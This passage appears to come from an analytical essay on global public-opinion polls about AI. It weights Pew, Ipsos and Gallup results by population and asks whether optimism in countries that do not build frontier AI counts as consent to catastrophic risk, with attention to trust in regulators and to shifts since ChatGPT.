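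Together, the two answers give a rough limit on the highest risk a person would accept. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and wants to maintain the current pace appears to accept at least that much risk. If she gives the same estimate but wants an indefinite pause, her limit appears to be below 5%, unless she objects mainly to something else about AI, such as unemployment. People who want to slow down are harder to place, because they may expect a slower pace to reduce the risk while preserving most of the benefits.

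Researchers would learn more about acceptance by asking these two questions in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil than by asking another round of questions about excitement. They would first need to improve the slider, which starts at 0%, probably pulling answers down, and moves in steps of 1%. Many people's thresholds may be far below 1%, especially for a danger they didn't choose. A respondent who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand, and considers that much too high, would have to leave the slider at zero, and researchers couldn't distinguish her from someone who thinks there is no risk.

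## What changes when countries are weighted by population

Whether the non-developer majority would accept the risk of catastrophe depends on how many people hold each view, but pollsters mostly publish country-level figures. Ipsos says it does not adjust its average for population, so Ireland counts as much as India.

Pew's medians aren't weighted by population either. In its 2025 survey, 19% of Indian adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and the 25-country median was 34%. If another 144 million Indian adults had felt this way, India's figure would have risen to 33%, but the median would have stayed the same because India would still have been below it.

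Gallup's tally of 34 mostly positive countries out of 37, which Chalfant reports, has the same problem. It gives Malta, with just over half a million people, the same weight as Egypt, with nearly 120 million, and it counts a one-point lead the same as a fifty-point lead.

### Weighting Pew's 2025 survey

Pew's 2025 poll suits population weighting because Poushter and colleagues publish every country's answers. The weight of country $i$ is its share of the total adult population, $w_i = N_i/\sum_j N_j$, where $N_i$ is its number of adults. Without the United States, the poll covers 24 non-developer countries with about 2.34 billion adults. The table uses approximate adult populations for 2025, in line with United Nations estimates, and shows how much each country adds to the share of people who are more concerned than excited.

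| Country | Adults (millions) | Weight | More concerned than excited | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,030 | 44.0% | 19% | 8.4 |
| Indonesia | 205 | 8.8% | 32% | 2.8 |
| Brazil | 163 | 7.0% | 48% | 3.3 |
| Nigeria | 123 | 5.3% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Japan | 106 | 4.5% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Mexico | 94 | 4.0% | 35% | 1.4 |
| The other 18 | 619 | 26.5% | 35% | 9.1 |
| All 24 | 2,340 | 100% | 28% | 27.6 |

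About 28% of these adults were mainly concerned, compared with the published median of 34%. Another 16% were mainly excited, the same as the median. 42% felt both equally, and 15% gave no answer. Weighting by total population instead of adult population lowers the mainly concerned share to 27%.

So weighting makes the non-developer countries look less worried, but no more excited.

### How much depends on India

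In the 23 countries other than India, 34% of adults were mainly concerned, the same as the published median, so the whole effect of weighting comes from India. A ten-point change of opinion in India would move the total by 4.4 points, compared with less than 0.04 for the same change in Sweden.

A common measure of this kind of concentration is the effective number of countries,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

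which would be 24 if all the countries were the same size. Here it is about 4.6. A figure that appears to summarise 24 surveys is about as concentrated as one that summarises four or five.

The weighted result depends heavily on how the Indians who gave no answer are treated. They were 26% of the Indian sample, or about 268 million adults, which is more than the adult population of Indonesia. If all of them had been mainly concerned, the weighted share who were mainly concerned across the 24 countries would rise from 28% to 39%. A more moderate assumption is that people who didn't answer in each country would have split like those who did. Concern would then be 32% and excitement 19%, and most of the difference between the weighted share and the median would disappear.

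Weighting also can't correct an unrepresentative sample, and it can make the error larger. In India, the Google poll described earlier interviewed urban and better-off people online. Across the ten non-developer countries listed from that poll, the simple average of people leaning towards excitement is 57%, and the population-weighted share is 65%. But the weighted share uses the urban figure of 69% for all of India. If only half of the Indians outside towns and cities leaned towards excitement, the weighted share would fall to 58%, almost the same as the simple average.

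The simple average at least limits the harm that one bad sample can do. With population weights, the quality of the Indian survey matters more than that of all the others combined in the Google poll, and nearly as much in Pew's. For learning what most non-developers think, a very good survey in India is probably a better use of money than adding another ten small countries.

### Which countries to include

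The calculation above doesn't include China, which Pew didn't survey. In polls that do include it, Chinese answers can determine the result. China has about a fifth of the world's adults, and 85% of its Ipsos respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. If exactly half of people everywhere else agreed, adding China would raise the world figure to 57%. A writer could then report that most of humanity sees more benefits than drawbacks in AI, even though people outside China were evenly divided.

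Excluding the United States has the opposite effect. Adding American adults to Pew's 24 countries raises the share who were mainly concerned from 28% to 30%. The rule that excludes the most enthusiastic developer therefore also excludes one of the most worried publics. Removing Britain, the borderline case, lowers the total by less than half a point.

Some versions of the argument for refusal are about people who bear the risk but gain little. That group is narrower than the non-developer majority, and any list of the countries in it is a guess, though national income is the obvious rough guide.

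| Pew 2025, weighted by adults | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 high-income countries | 35% | 48% | 16% | 2% |
| 9 middle-income countries | 25% | 40% | 15% | 19% |
| India alone | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| The other 8 middle-income countries | 34% | 42% | 15% | 9% |

Limiting the group to middle-income countries lowers concern, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for refusal. But India again accounts for the whole difference between rich and poorer populations in this survey. People in the other eight countries were about as concerned as people in the rich ones, and no more excited.

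India's place among the countries that gain little is also debatable. It has a large software industry, many engineers and a huge domestic market, so Indians may reasonably expect more from AI than Kenyans do. Those gains may not reach a farm labourer in Bihar, though, and classifying people by country puts her in the same group as a programmer in Bangalore.

### The people Pew did not survey

About 4.4 billion adults live outside the United States and China. About 53% of them live in Pew's 24 countries, and the poll provides no direct evidence about the other 47%.

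It is still possible to work out the highest and lowest figures that the missing countries could produce. Let $c$ be the share of non-developer adults who live in surveyed countries, and $p_w$ the weighted share in those countries. The true share $p$ must then satisfy

$$c\,p_w \le p \le c\,p_w + (1-c)$$

The lower limit is the share if nobody in the missing countries gives the answer, and the upper limit is the share if everybody does. With $c = 0.53$ and $p_w = 0.276$, between 15% and 62% of non-developer adults were mainly concerned. Total populations give almost the same range, 14% to 63%. Counting people in the surveyed countries who gave no answer as concerned raises the upper limit to about 70%. For excitement, the range is 8% to 55% before allowing for missing answers.

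These ranges are wide enough to allow a majority of non-developers to have been mainly concerned or mainly excited, though the extremes are hardly believable. For most non-developers to have been mainly concerned, about 75% of adults in the missing countries would have to have felt that way, but the highest share Pew found in any country was 50%. For most to have been mainly excited, the share in the missing countries would have to have been about 89%, and the highest Pew found was 29%, in Israel.

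Pew found the lowest level of concern in South Korea (16%) and the highest in Italy and the United States (50%). If opinion in the missing countries fell between those levels, the total would be between 22% and 38%. That range is a reasonable guess, but the missing countries include many of the poorest and several at war or under governments that make polling difficult, so people there may answer in ways that Pew hasn't seen.

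#### The largest gaps

Nine countries, each with more people than Germany, account for about 800 million of the missing adults: Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Public First's poll covers far fewer countries than Pew's but nearly as many people. GZERO Media lists 14 countries in the poll besides the United States, and about 47% of non-developer adults live in them. The poll adds Vietnam but none of the other eight. About half of the people it covers live in India, so its results need the same caution.

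Ipsos's coverage is weakest in Africa, where the 2025 round of its AI Monitor included only South Africa. That round left out Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh. An average of the surveyed countries can't represent the non-developer majority, however the countries are weighted.

Pew's 2026 survey fills some of the gaps. The News International reports a sample of more than 50,000 people and mentions Malaysia, Singapore, the West Bank and East Jerusalem. These additions, together with Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Ghana and Sri Lanka, have roughly 410 million adults in total. If Pew kept all the earlier countries, the survey now covers about 62% of non-developer adults, and India's weight falls from 44% to 37%.

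If fewer than 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly concerned, as the Russian summary of Pew's results implies, adding Bangladesh to the 2025 data would lower the weighted share from 28% to about 27%. Pakistan, with 255 million people, could change the share more, but its effect would still be small because the data already include India. Adding Pakistan would lower the 2025 share by about one point if 10% of Pakistanis were mainly concerned, and raise it by a little more than one point if 50% were.

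A fair calculation for 2026 would need new figures for every country, especially India. Combining 2026 answers from Bangladesh with 2025 answers from everywhere else shows only how much the additional countries could matter.

### A baseline from before ChatGPT

The World Risk Poll is the widest probability survey on whether people expect AI to do good or harm. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries in 2019, and about 125,000 in 121 countries in 2021. The poll asked respondents whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

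This question is in some ways closer to the original claim than Pew's, because it asks about consequences instead of feelings and about the next two decades instead of daily life. But a respondent who answers "mostly harm" could be thinking of unemployment or surveillance as easily as catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, the 2019 question also described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". Respondents who heard that description probably imagined something quite different from a chatbot that helps with homework.

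Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports the 2021 results as shares of the world's population, which few other pollsters do. The survey covered nearly every part of the world and found that 39% of people expected AI to mostly help, 28% expected it to mostly harm, and about a third gave neither answer.

The 11-point lead for "mostly help" depends largely on one region. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* gives figures for Eastern Asia of 57% mostly help and 13% mostly harm. Eastern Asia has nearly a quarter of the world's adults, and most of them are Chinese. Taking the region out of the world figures gives

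$$\frac{0.39 - 0.235 \times 0.57}{1 - 0.235} \approx 0.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.28 - 0.235 \times 0.13}{1 - 0.235} \approx 0.33$$

Outside Eastern Asia, about a third of people expected AI to mostly help and about a third expected it to mostly harm. This comparison is approximate, because the published figures are rounded and the calculation also excludes Japan and South Korea, which don't build frontier AI. It includes the United States, which was probably more worried than average, and excluding it too might restore a lead of a point or two for "mostly help". Still, most of the worldwide lead for "mostly help" came from Eastern Asia, the region that includes China.

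The regional results from 2019 look different from the usual story about optimistic poor countries and fearful rich ones.

| Region or country, 2019 | AI will mostly harm people here |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49% |
| North America | 47% |
| Europe | 43% |
| Southeast Asia | 25% |
| East Asia | 11% |
| China | 9% |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* summarises the 2019 pattern as greater worry in the West than in the East. That describes Europe and East Asia well, but the most worried region was Latin America, which builds no frontier AI and is much poorer than Europe. Ipsos now places Latin Americans among the more enthusiastic publics, while Pew's face-to-face interviews in Brazil are closer to the 2019 results.

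China also stands out within its region. In China, 9% of people expected mostly harm. If the East Asian figure is weighted by population, the share in the rest of the region was between 17% and 30%, allowing for rounding. The regional figure is therefore a poor guide to Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

In 2021, 51% of people in Eastern Africa, one of the poorest regions in the world, expected AI to mostly harm people in their country. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people in some countries may see AI as a way to reinforce existing discrimination and inequalities of power. That may be right, but the survey's description of AI as thinking robots could simply have made people fear for their jobs.

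The result shows how risky it is to guess what the unsurveyed half of the population thinks. Kenya was the only Eastern African country in Pew's 2025 survey, and it has roughly one in nine of the region's people. The survey did not cover Ethiopia, Tanzania or Uganda. It found that 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned about AI, but its question is too different from the older one to show whether Eastern Africans have become less worried.

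People in Southeast Asia were neither especially hopeful nor especially fearful about AI. Roupakia's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* reports that 36% of men and 30% of women in the region expected mostly benefits, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide, according to the World Risk Poll. Only a quarter of people in the region expected mostly harm in 2019. These figures suggest that many had no firm expectation, so the enthusiasm Ipsos now finds in Indonesia and Thailand seems less likely to be a deep-rooted cultural trait.

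Nobody seems to have repeated the question since ChatGPT's release. The World Risk Poll runs every two years, but Our World in Data's dataset of its AI answers covers only 2019 to 2021. Repeating the question in the same countries would cost far less than designing a new survey, and would give the first nearly global comparison of answers from before and after people could try chatbots.

### Two majorities that the polls do not show

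The weighted figures give little support to the claim that most people in non-developer countries already oppose the risk. Only 28% of adults in Pew's 24 countries were even mainly concerned about AI in daily life. For that share to reach a majority across all non-developer countries, concern in the countries Pew didn't survey would have to be higher than any level Pew has recorded.

The opposite statement has slightly weaker support. Only 16% were mainly excited, and weighting by population did not raise that figure, even though it gave the most influence to India, supposedly one of the most enthusiastic countries. Polls without a middle answer, such as Google's, do produce an optimistic majority, but mainly by treating the views of urban Indians as those of the whole country.

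Either side could claim a majority by counting the 42% who felt equally concerned and excited. With them included, 70% of these adults were at least as concerned as excited, and 58% were at least as excited as concerned. This middle group determines which side has the majority, and Pew's question can't show which way they would lean if someone told them the odds.

### Persons, countries and consents

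Global acceptance can also be judged by counting each country equally, as the UN General Assembly does in its votes. Two-thirds of its members can have as little as about 8% of the world's population. The Pew results look much more negative when counted this way. In 22 of the 24 non-developer countries, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, with Israel and South Korea as the exceptions. India, where the margin was only three points, counts as only one of the 22.

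The European Union counts both countries and population. For many decisions, its Council requires support from at least 55% of member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A similar rule for frontier AI would prevent a few very large countries from accepting the risk for everybody and many tiny ones from blocking it.

If each person's consent is necessary, even a small minority matters. The 28% of adults in Pew's 24 countries who were mainly concerned about AI amount to about 645 million people. If a tenth of them refused a risk of catastrophe when told about it, about 65 million people would be exposed to a danger they had rejected.

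## Whether acceptance depends on trust in those who control AI

Consent often comes with conditions. A mother signs the form for a school trip because she knows the teacher who will drive the minibus. If the school then hires a driver she has never met, she hasn't agreed to that trip, even though the school has her signature. People who welcome AI may similarly be assuming that a government they trust will keep it safe.

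In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. But India and Indonesia don't control the companies that build frontier AI, and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that many people trusted neither the United States nor China to regulate AI.

### The argument from conditional acceptance

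This mismatch suggests an argument against reading optimism as consent:

1. Many people who welcome AI would accept its risks only if a government they trust kept it under control.
2. The government they trust to do this is their own.
3. Their own government does not control the development of frontier AI.
4. Therefore, their optimism is not consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition in a non-developer country, though governments there have some influence. They can ban a product, and the European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that sell the most capable models in Europe. But neither power would let these governments stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a dangerous system and using it internally.

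The effect of a mistaken belief about control can be large. Suppose a woman in Delhi thinks the probability of catastrophe is $p_c$ if her government is in control and $p_u$ if it isn't, and puts the chance that it is in control at $q$. The risk she believes she faces is

$$q\,p_c + (1-q)\,p_u$$

and she accepts it if it is no higher than her acceptable-risk threshold $p^*$, which means that

$$q \ge \frac{p_u - p^*}{p_u - p_c}$$

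If the risk is 0.1% when her government is in control ($p_c$) and 5% when it isn't ($p_u$), and her threshold is 1%, she has to be at least 82% sure that her government is in control. At 90% she believes the risk is 0.59% and accepts it. If she learns that the chance of her government being in control is only 10%, the risk rises to 4.5% and she refuses, although she likes AI as much as before.

This calculation assumes she cares about control only because it makes a catastrophe less likely. She might also object to foreigners deciding for her, even if they were as careful as her own government.

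### Whether enthusiasts trust their governments more

In 19 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. This is what we would expect if optimism rests on trust in one's own government. In Greece, 51% of those who were mainly excited trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. The gap was 26 percentage points in both South Korea and Australia, and 12 in Indonesia.

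However, the link is weakest where the argument needs it most. It appears in all 15 high-income countries outside the United States but in only four of the nine middle-income ones (Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico). Pew reports no significant difference in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Turkey. (It couldn't test the United States, where it asked the two questions in separate surveys.)

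In India this may be because nearly everyone trusts the government, so enthusiasts can't trust it much more than others do. That doesn't explain Nigeria or Kenya, where only about half of people trust it. Excitement and trust could still be modestly linked in those two countries. Only about a fifth of Nigerians and a sixth of Kenyans were mainly excited, so Pew could easily have missed a difference in trust of less than ten points.

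Enthusiasts also tend to trust other governments more. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Mexico, the figures for trust in China were 56% and 32%. Enthusiasm may therefore go with general trust in institutions rather than a specific belief that one's own government has AI under control.

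Countries with more trust also tend to be less concerned about AI. Across Pew's 24 non-developer countries, being mainly concerned about AI has a correlation of about −0.5 with trusting one's own country and about −0.6 with trusting the United States. Without India and Greece, the two extremes, the first correlation weakens to −0.3. Ipsos (2026) also cites trust in government regulation as part of the explanation for nervousness about AI, and describes the United States as an outlier with low trust and high nervousness.

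### Trust in the countries that build frontier AI

The second premise, that people trust their own government, holds in only some countries. The table shows the share of adults in 2025 with some or a lot of trust in each power to regulate AI use effectively. The first nine are Pew's middle-income countries.

| Country | Own country | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% | 44% |
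| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Turkey | 60% | 23% | 32% | 36% |
| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Argentina | 33% | 35% | 39% | 31% |
| Germany | 70% | 33% | 23% | 71% |
| South Korea | 55% | 58% | 21% | 53% |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | 7% | 43% |
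| Greece | 22% | 37% | 34% | 38% |
| United States | 44% | 44% | 13% | 43% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 37% | 27% | 53% |

Kenyans and Nigerians trusted both the United States and China, the countries that build frontier AI, more than they trusted their own. If their acceptance of AI depends on trusting the government that controls it, they may accept AI under American or Chinese control.

Weighted by adult population, about 52% of people in the 24 non-developer countries trust the United States, about 33% trust China, and about 69% trust their own country. The medians of 37% for the United States and 27% for China are lower and make the developers look widely distrusted. India again accounts for much of the difference, and without it the weighted figure for the United States falls to 43%.

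About half of these adults trust the leading developer country, which is a serious problem for the argument. But a deadly mistake could come from either the United States or China, and trusting the United States does little to reassure an Indian about a dangerous Chinese system. Only 27% of Indians trust China, so at most 27% can trust both countries. Applying the same limit to every country and weighting by population gives a maximum of 32% of adults in the 24 countries who trusted both, so at least two-thirds did not express trust in both.

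The argument is therefore stronger when it concerns trust in the developers rather than trust in people's own governments. A Mexican who moderately trusts her own government still has reason to withhold consent if she trusts neither the US nor the Chinese government.

*The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most people in Public First's 15-country poll thought China led the United States in AI capability, but that China trailed on trust. More than 90% of respondents believed AI would transform the world, according to *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026).

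#### Newer figures from middle-income countries

In 2026 Pew surveyed seven middle-income countries about trust in China, the United States and the EU. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

These figures don't show that trust in China jumped from 27% to 43%, since most of the 25 countries were rich. Among the nine middle-income countries in 2025, the medians were already 39% for China, 50% for the United States and 42% for the EU. Even that comparison is unreliable, because Pew's 2025 survey didn't include any of the five places where China now leads.

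Some of the change in trust is still likely to be real. Pew's Moira Fagan said that views of China had become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably affects trust on AI too. But the ranking matters less to the argument than the overall level of trust. In the median country, fewer than half of people trusted any of the three.

#### Doubts inside the United States

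The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. In 2025, people in eight of 24 other countries surveyed, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, trusted the United States on AI more than Americans did.

American opinion on whether to trust the United States to regulate AI is partly partisan, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats expressing trust, so it doesn't prove the Indians and Nigerians wrong. But it does suggest that some of the trust abroad comes from knowing little about how the United States regulates AI, and that this trust might fall if people knew more.

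### What people may mean by trusting their government

Pew asked whether people trust each power to regulate the *use* of AI. An Indian respondent could reasonably take this to mean rules for Indian hospitals, banks and schools, which her government controls. If she did, she isn't mistaken about who runs OpenAI, and her answer doesn't show that she would withdraw her support if she learned that India doesn't run it.

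This reply is good, but it doesn't help those who infer acceptance from optimism. If she was thinking about hospitals and banks, her favourable view of AI was probably about them too, and she has expressed no view on frontier development.

Answers about whom people trust to regulate AI may have little to do with AI. In most of the countries Pew polled, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. In Nigeria, the figure was 79% for each of two very different powers, which suggests that many Nigerians were expressing general goodwill. Many of the Indians who trusted their country to regulate AI had not told Pew that they had heard of AI.

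Caution may also raise reported trust, because people may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger in their home. If that were widespread, trust should be higher where Pew interviewed face to face. It was only slightly higher, with a median of 57% in the ten face-to-face countries and 55% in the 14 where Pew used the telephone or the web. Many Argentines and Brazilians told face-to-face interviewers that they distrusted their governments, and 70% of Germans expressed trust by telephone. Caution could still inflate the figure in a particular country, such as India.

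According to Stanford HAI, a 2025 Ipsos online poll found that 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew's figure was almost the same, at 74%, although the Ipsos sample was more urban. Indonesians' trust in their government therefore seems fairly robust to survey method, though it is unclear what they trust it to do. In the Ipsos poll, trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%).

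### Demand for rules

People who welcome AI also want governments to regulate it, as we would expect if they assume that somebody will control it. In a 16-country poll by Carleton University, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Ipsos, a clear majority agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of AI (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025, *Ipsos Global Survey*). Support was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most positive about AI's benefits.

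Hampson and colleagues think people embrace new technology because they believe good governance will hold its makers to account. They compare AI rules to the traffic laws that helped make mass car ownership possible.

The poll doesn't show whether people's acceptance of AI depends on regulation. A person can want AI regulated and still prefer unregulated AI to none, just as most drivers want speed limits but few would give up driving if the government abolished them.

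Other surveys also found broad demand for AI regulation. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of people across 47 countries said AI needs regulation, while only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. The study also found majority support for international laws in every country, which is more relevant to catastrophe because national laws in Kenya or Peru can't bind a foreign developer. Ipsos found that 80% of people across 32 countries thought companies should have to disclose when a product uses AI. Indonesians, who are among the most excited about AI, were the most likely to think so, at 91%.

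People can want AI regulation without trusting the government that would write it. Americans have unusually little trust in their government on AI, yet more of them fear that federal regulation won't go far enough (41%) than that it will go too far (27%), according to Stanford HAI. Demand for rules therefore can't show that people believe AI is under control, and for some it may reflect a belief that it isn't.

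#### Worry about data

Much of this demand for regulation comes from concerns such as privacy rather than fear of catastrophe. In the Carleton, CIGI and Ipsos poll, 84% of people were concerned about their online privacy, 11 points more than in 2021. In India, Kenya and South Africa, nearly everyone worried about how others handle their data. Someone in India who wants the government to regulate AI may mainly want to stop companies from selling her phone number.

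The privacy figures also don't fit easily with Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, in which 74% of Indians trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. This was the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 34% of Americans. Perhaps Indians worry about fraudsters but trust companies, or perhaps the Indian respondents were inclined to agree both with statements expressing worry and with statements expressing trust.

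There is one hint that people distinguish everyday AI from frontier AI. Hampson and colleagues report that about half of people had confidence in AI built for a single task, such as translation, but that confidence fell when they heard terms like "super intelligence". Trust in a government's ability to regulate AI might fall too, but the polls on regulation don't mention such systems.

### A question that would separate the two

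To find out whether acceptance is conditional, a pollster could describe the same bargain to everyone and vary only who is in control. For example, respondents in Indonesia could read that advanced AI might double ordinary Indonesians' incomes within 20 years, but has a 1% chance of killing most people in the world, including in Indonesia. The pollster would then randomly assign each person one of three versions:

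- **A.** The text doesn't mention who controls the technology.
- **B.** The Indonesian government can stop any system that it considers unsafe.
- **C.** American and Chinese companies and governments decide, and Indonesia can't stop them.

Everyone then answers the same question: should development go ahead or not?

If support is equally high in all three groups, acceptance doesn't depend on control. If it is higher in group B than in group C, the difference is the net share of people whose acceptance depends on their own government having a veto. With about 1,000 randomly chosen people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.4 points, so the survey could detect any difference large enough to matter much to the argument.

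If every version states the 1% risk, the survey can't measure the effect of people's belief that their own government would make a catastrophe less likely, which is probably the main reason they care about control. The pollster should therefore give half of each group a text that mentions the danger without a number. If B and C differ only in that half, the difference would come from beliefs about safety. If they also differ when the risk is fixed at 1%, that would mean people also object to foreigners making the decision.

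Version A, like the existing polls, doesn't specify who is in charge, so it shows what people assume. If its result is close to B's and well above C's, ordinary favourable answers overstate acceptance, because respondents are imagining a veto that their government doesn't have. If A is close to C, respondents have probably already taken foreign control into account, and the argument from conditional acceptance fails.

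## How opinion has moved since ChatGPT's release

Anyone who infers consent from the optimism gap assumes that the gap will last. If Indonesians like AI only because they haven't yet had whatever experience put Canadians off it, their present answers are weak evidence of what they would accept in five years.

The gap between countries predates ChatGPT. Ipsos interviewed people for its first AI Monitor in November and December 2021, a year before the chatbot's release. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that 78% of people in China and 71% in India already thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States and 31% in France. Ipsos titled the press release *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022).

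### Countries that come and go

The yearly averages in the Ipsos series are hard to compare because the countries included in them keep changing. Ipsos published figures for China in 2022, 2024 and 2026 but not in 2023 or 2025. Russia and Saudi Arabia were in the first round but were no longer included by 2024.

A change in the countries covered can hide a real change in opinion. In India, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 60% in 2022 to 63% in 2023. The 2022 average was 64% with China included, but China was missing in 2023, so comparing the two overall averages would suggest a slight fall.

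Changes in which countries are counted can make a small shift in opinion look larger. Stanford HAI reports that the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while Ipsos (2025) reports 56% for 2025. Stanford had China's figures, which Ipsos left out, but adding them would raise the Ipsos average only to about 57%, so part of the difference is unexplained. In the 24 countries with comparable figures for every round, the share rose by one point.

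Those 24 countries exclude India. Ipsos printed Indian figures in each year's report, but its 2026 report leaves India's columns for 2023 to 2025 blank. A chart of yearly changes in the 2026 report also doesn't seem to match the report's country columns. The columns are safer to use because they agree with what Ipsos has published separately about Britain.

### The jump in nervousness

Sixteen of the 24 countries are high-income and eight are middle-income (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa and Turkey). The table gives simple averages for each group, calculated from the country figures in the 2022 and 2025 reports and in Ipsos (2024). Ipsos did not ask about excitement in the first round.

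| Average share who agree | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous: high-income | 38% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI products make me nervous: middle-income | 41% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| AI products make me excited: high-income | – | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| AI products make me excited: middle-income | – | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| More benefits than drawbacks: high-income | 43% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
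| More benefits than drawbacks: middle-income | 62% | 65% | 64% | 64% |

Across all 24 countries, the share of people nervous about AI rose from 39% to 51% between the first two rounds and has hardly moved since, at 50%, 52% and then 50% in 2026. It rose in both rich and middle-income countries, which ended up equally nervous. As in the Melbourne study, the optimism gap between the two groups reflects a difference in hope rather than nervousness, as it did before ChatGPT's release.

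More surprisingly, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by three points in both groups over the same period, even as people became more nervous.

Changes in a single country need more caution, because many of the Ipsos samples contain only about 500 people. If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two random samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people agree in successive years, the margin of error on the change is

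$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 500 respondents per country each year and opinion near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a country's change between two years is 6.2 points. For the 24-country average, it is at most about 1.3 points. Online panels aren't random samples, so both figures understate the uncertainty, but they are useful as rough guides. Chance can't plausibly explain a 12-point rise in the average, but a one-point change is too small to interpret.

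Ipsos reports that nervousness about AI was higher in every market in 2026 than five years earlier. In South Africa it was 52% in the first round and 47% in 2025, so for this to be true it must have risen by about six points between 2025 and 2026. South Africans may have become more nervous, but with a sample of 500, sampling error alone could produce a change of that size.

#### When Americans became worried

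The first two Ipsos rounds were 18 months apart, too far to show when the jump happened, but Pew Research Center's yearly American surveys narrow down the timing. The table lists Pew's results alongside the American figures from Ipsos, by interview year.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: more excited than concerned | Ipsos: AI products make me nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 52% |
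| 2022 | 38% | 15% | No survey |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 63% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 64% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 64% |

Pew surveyed people from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and found that concern about AI had barely changed. By the first week of August 2023, it had risen by 14 points. Tens of millions of people tried a chatbot in those months, but AI researchers and company leaders also warned publicly about human extinction, and the surveys can't separate the two influences.

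The title of Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* is accurate, but nearly all of the growth in concern took place in those eight months. The two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is within sampling error. Two polls with different samples and questions show unusually similar patterns, with concern jumping in 2023 and then leveling off.

The national total hides some movement by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* describes rising worry and falling excitement among younger Americans. This counts against the expectation that Western publics will warm to AI as older people die.

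### What happened in 2026

The share of people who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of 28 countries between 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence of a worldwide decline, because if each country's figure had moved up or down at random, 17 or more would have fallen about one time in six. The average across 24 countries went from 53% to 52%.

Some of the individual changes are larger.

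| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, 2025 → 2026 | Excited, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 67% → 80% | 65% → 79% |
| Indonesia | 85% → 77% | 80% → 76% |
| Britain | 43% → 38% | 37% → 29% |
| United States | 42% → 38% | 38% → 33% |
| Canada | 40% → 34% | 31% → 26% |

Ipsos' *The British reserve* suggests that Britons may feel AI isn't living up to the hype, since only 35% say it has profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. British excitement about AI and the share of Indonesians who see more benefits than drawbacks each fell by eight points. Both falls are too large for sampling error alone to explain, but in a survey of 28 countries, one or two will usually show a change beyond the margin of error by chance.

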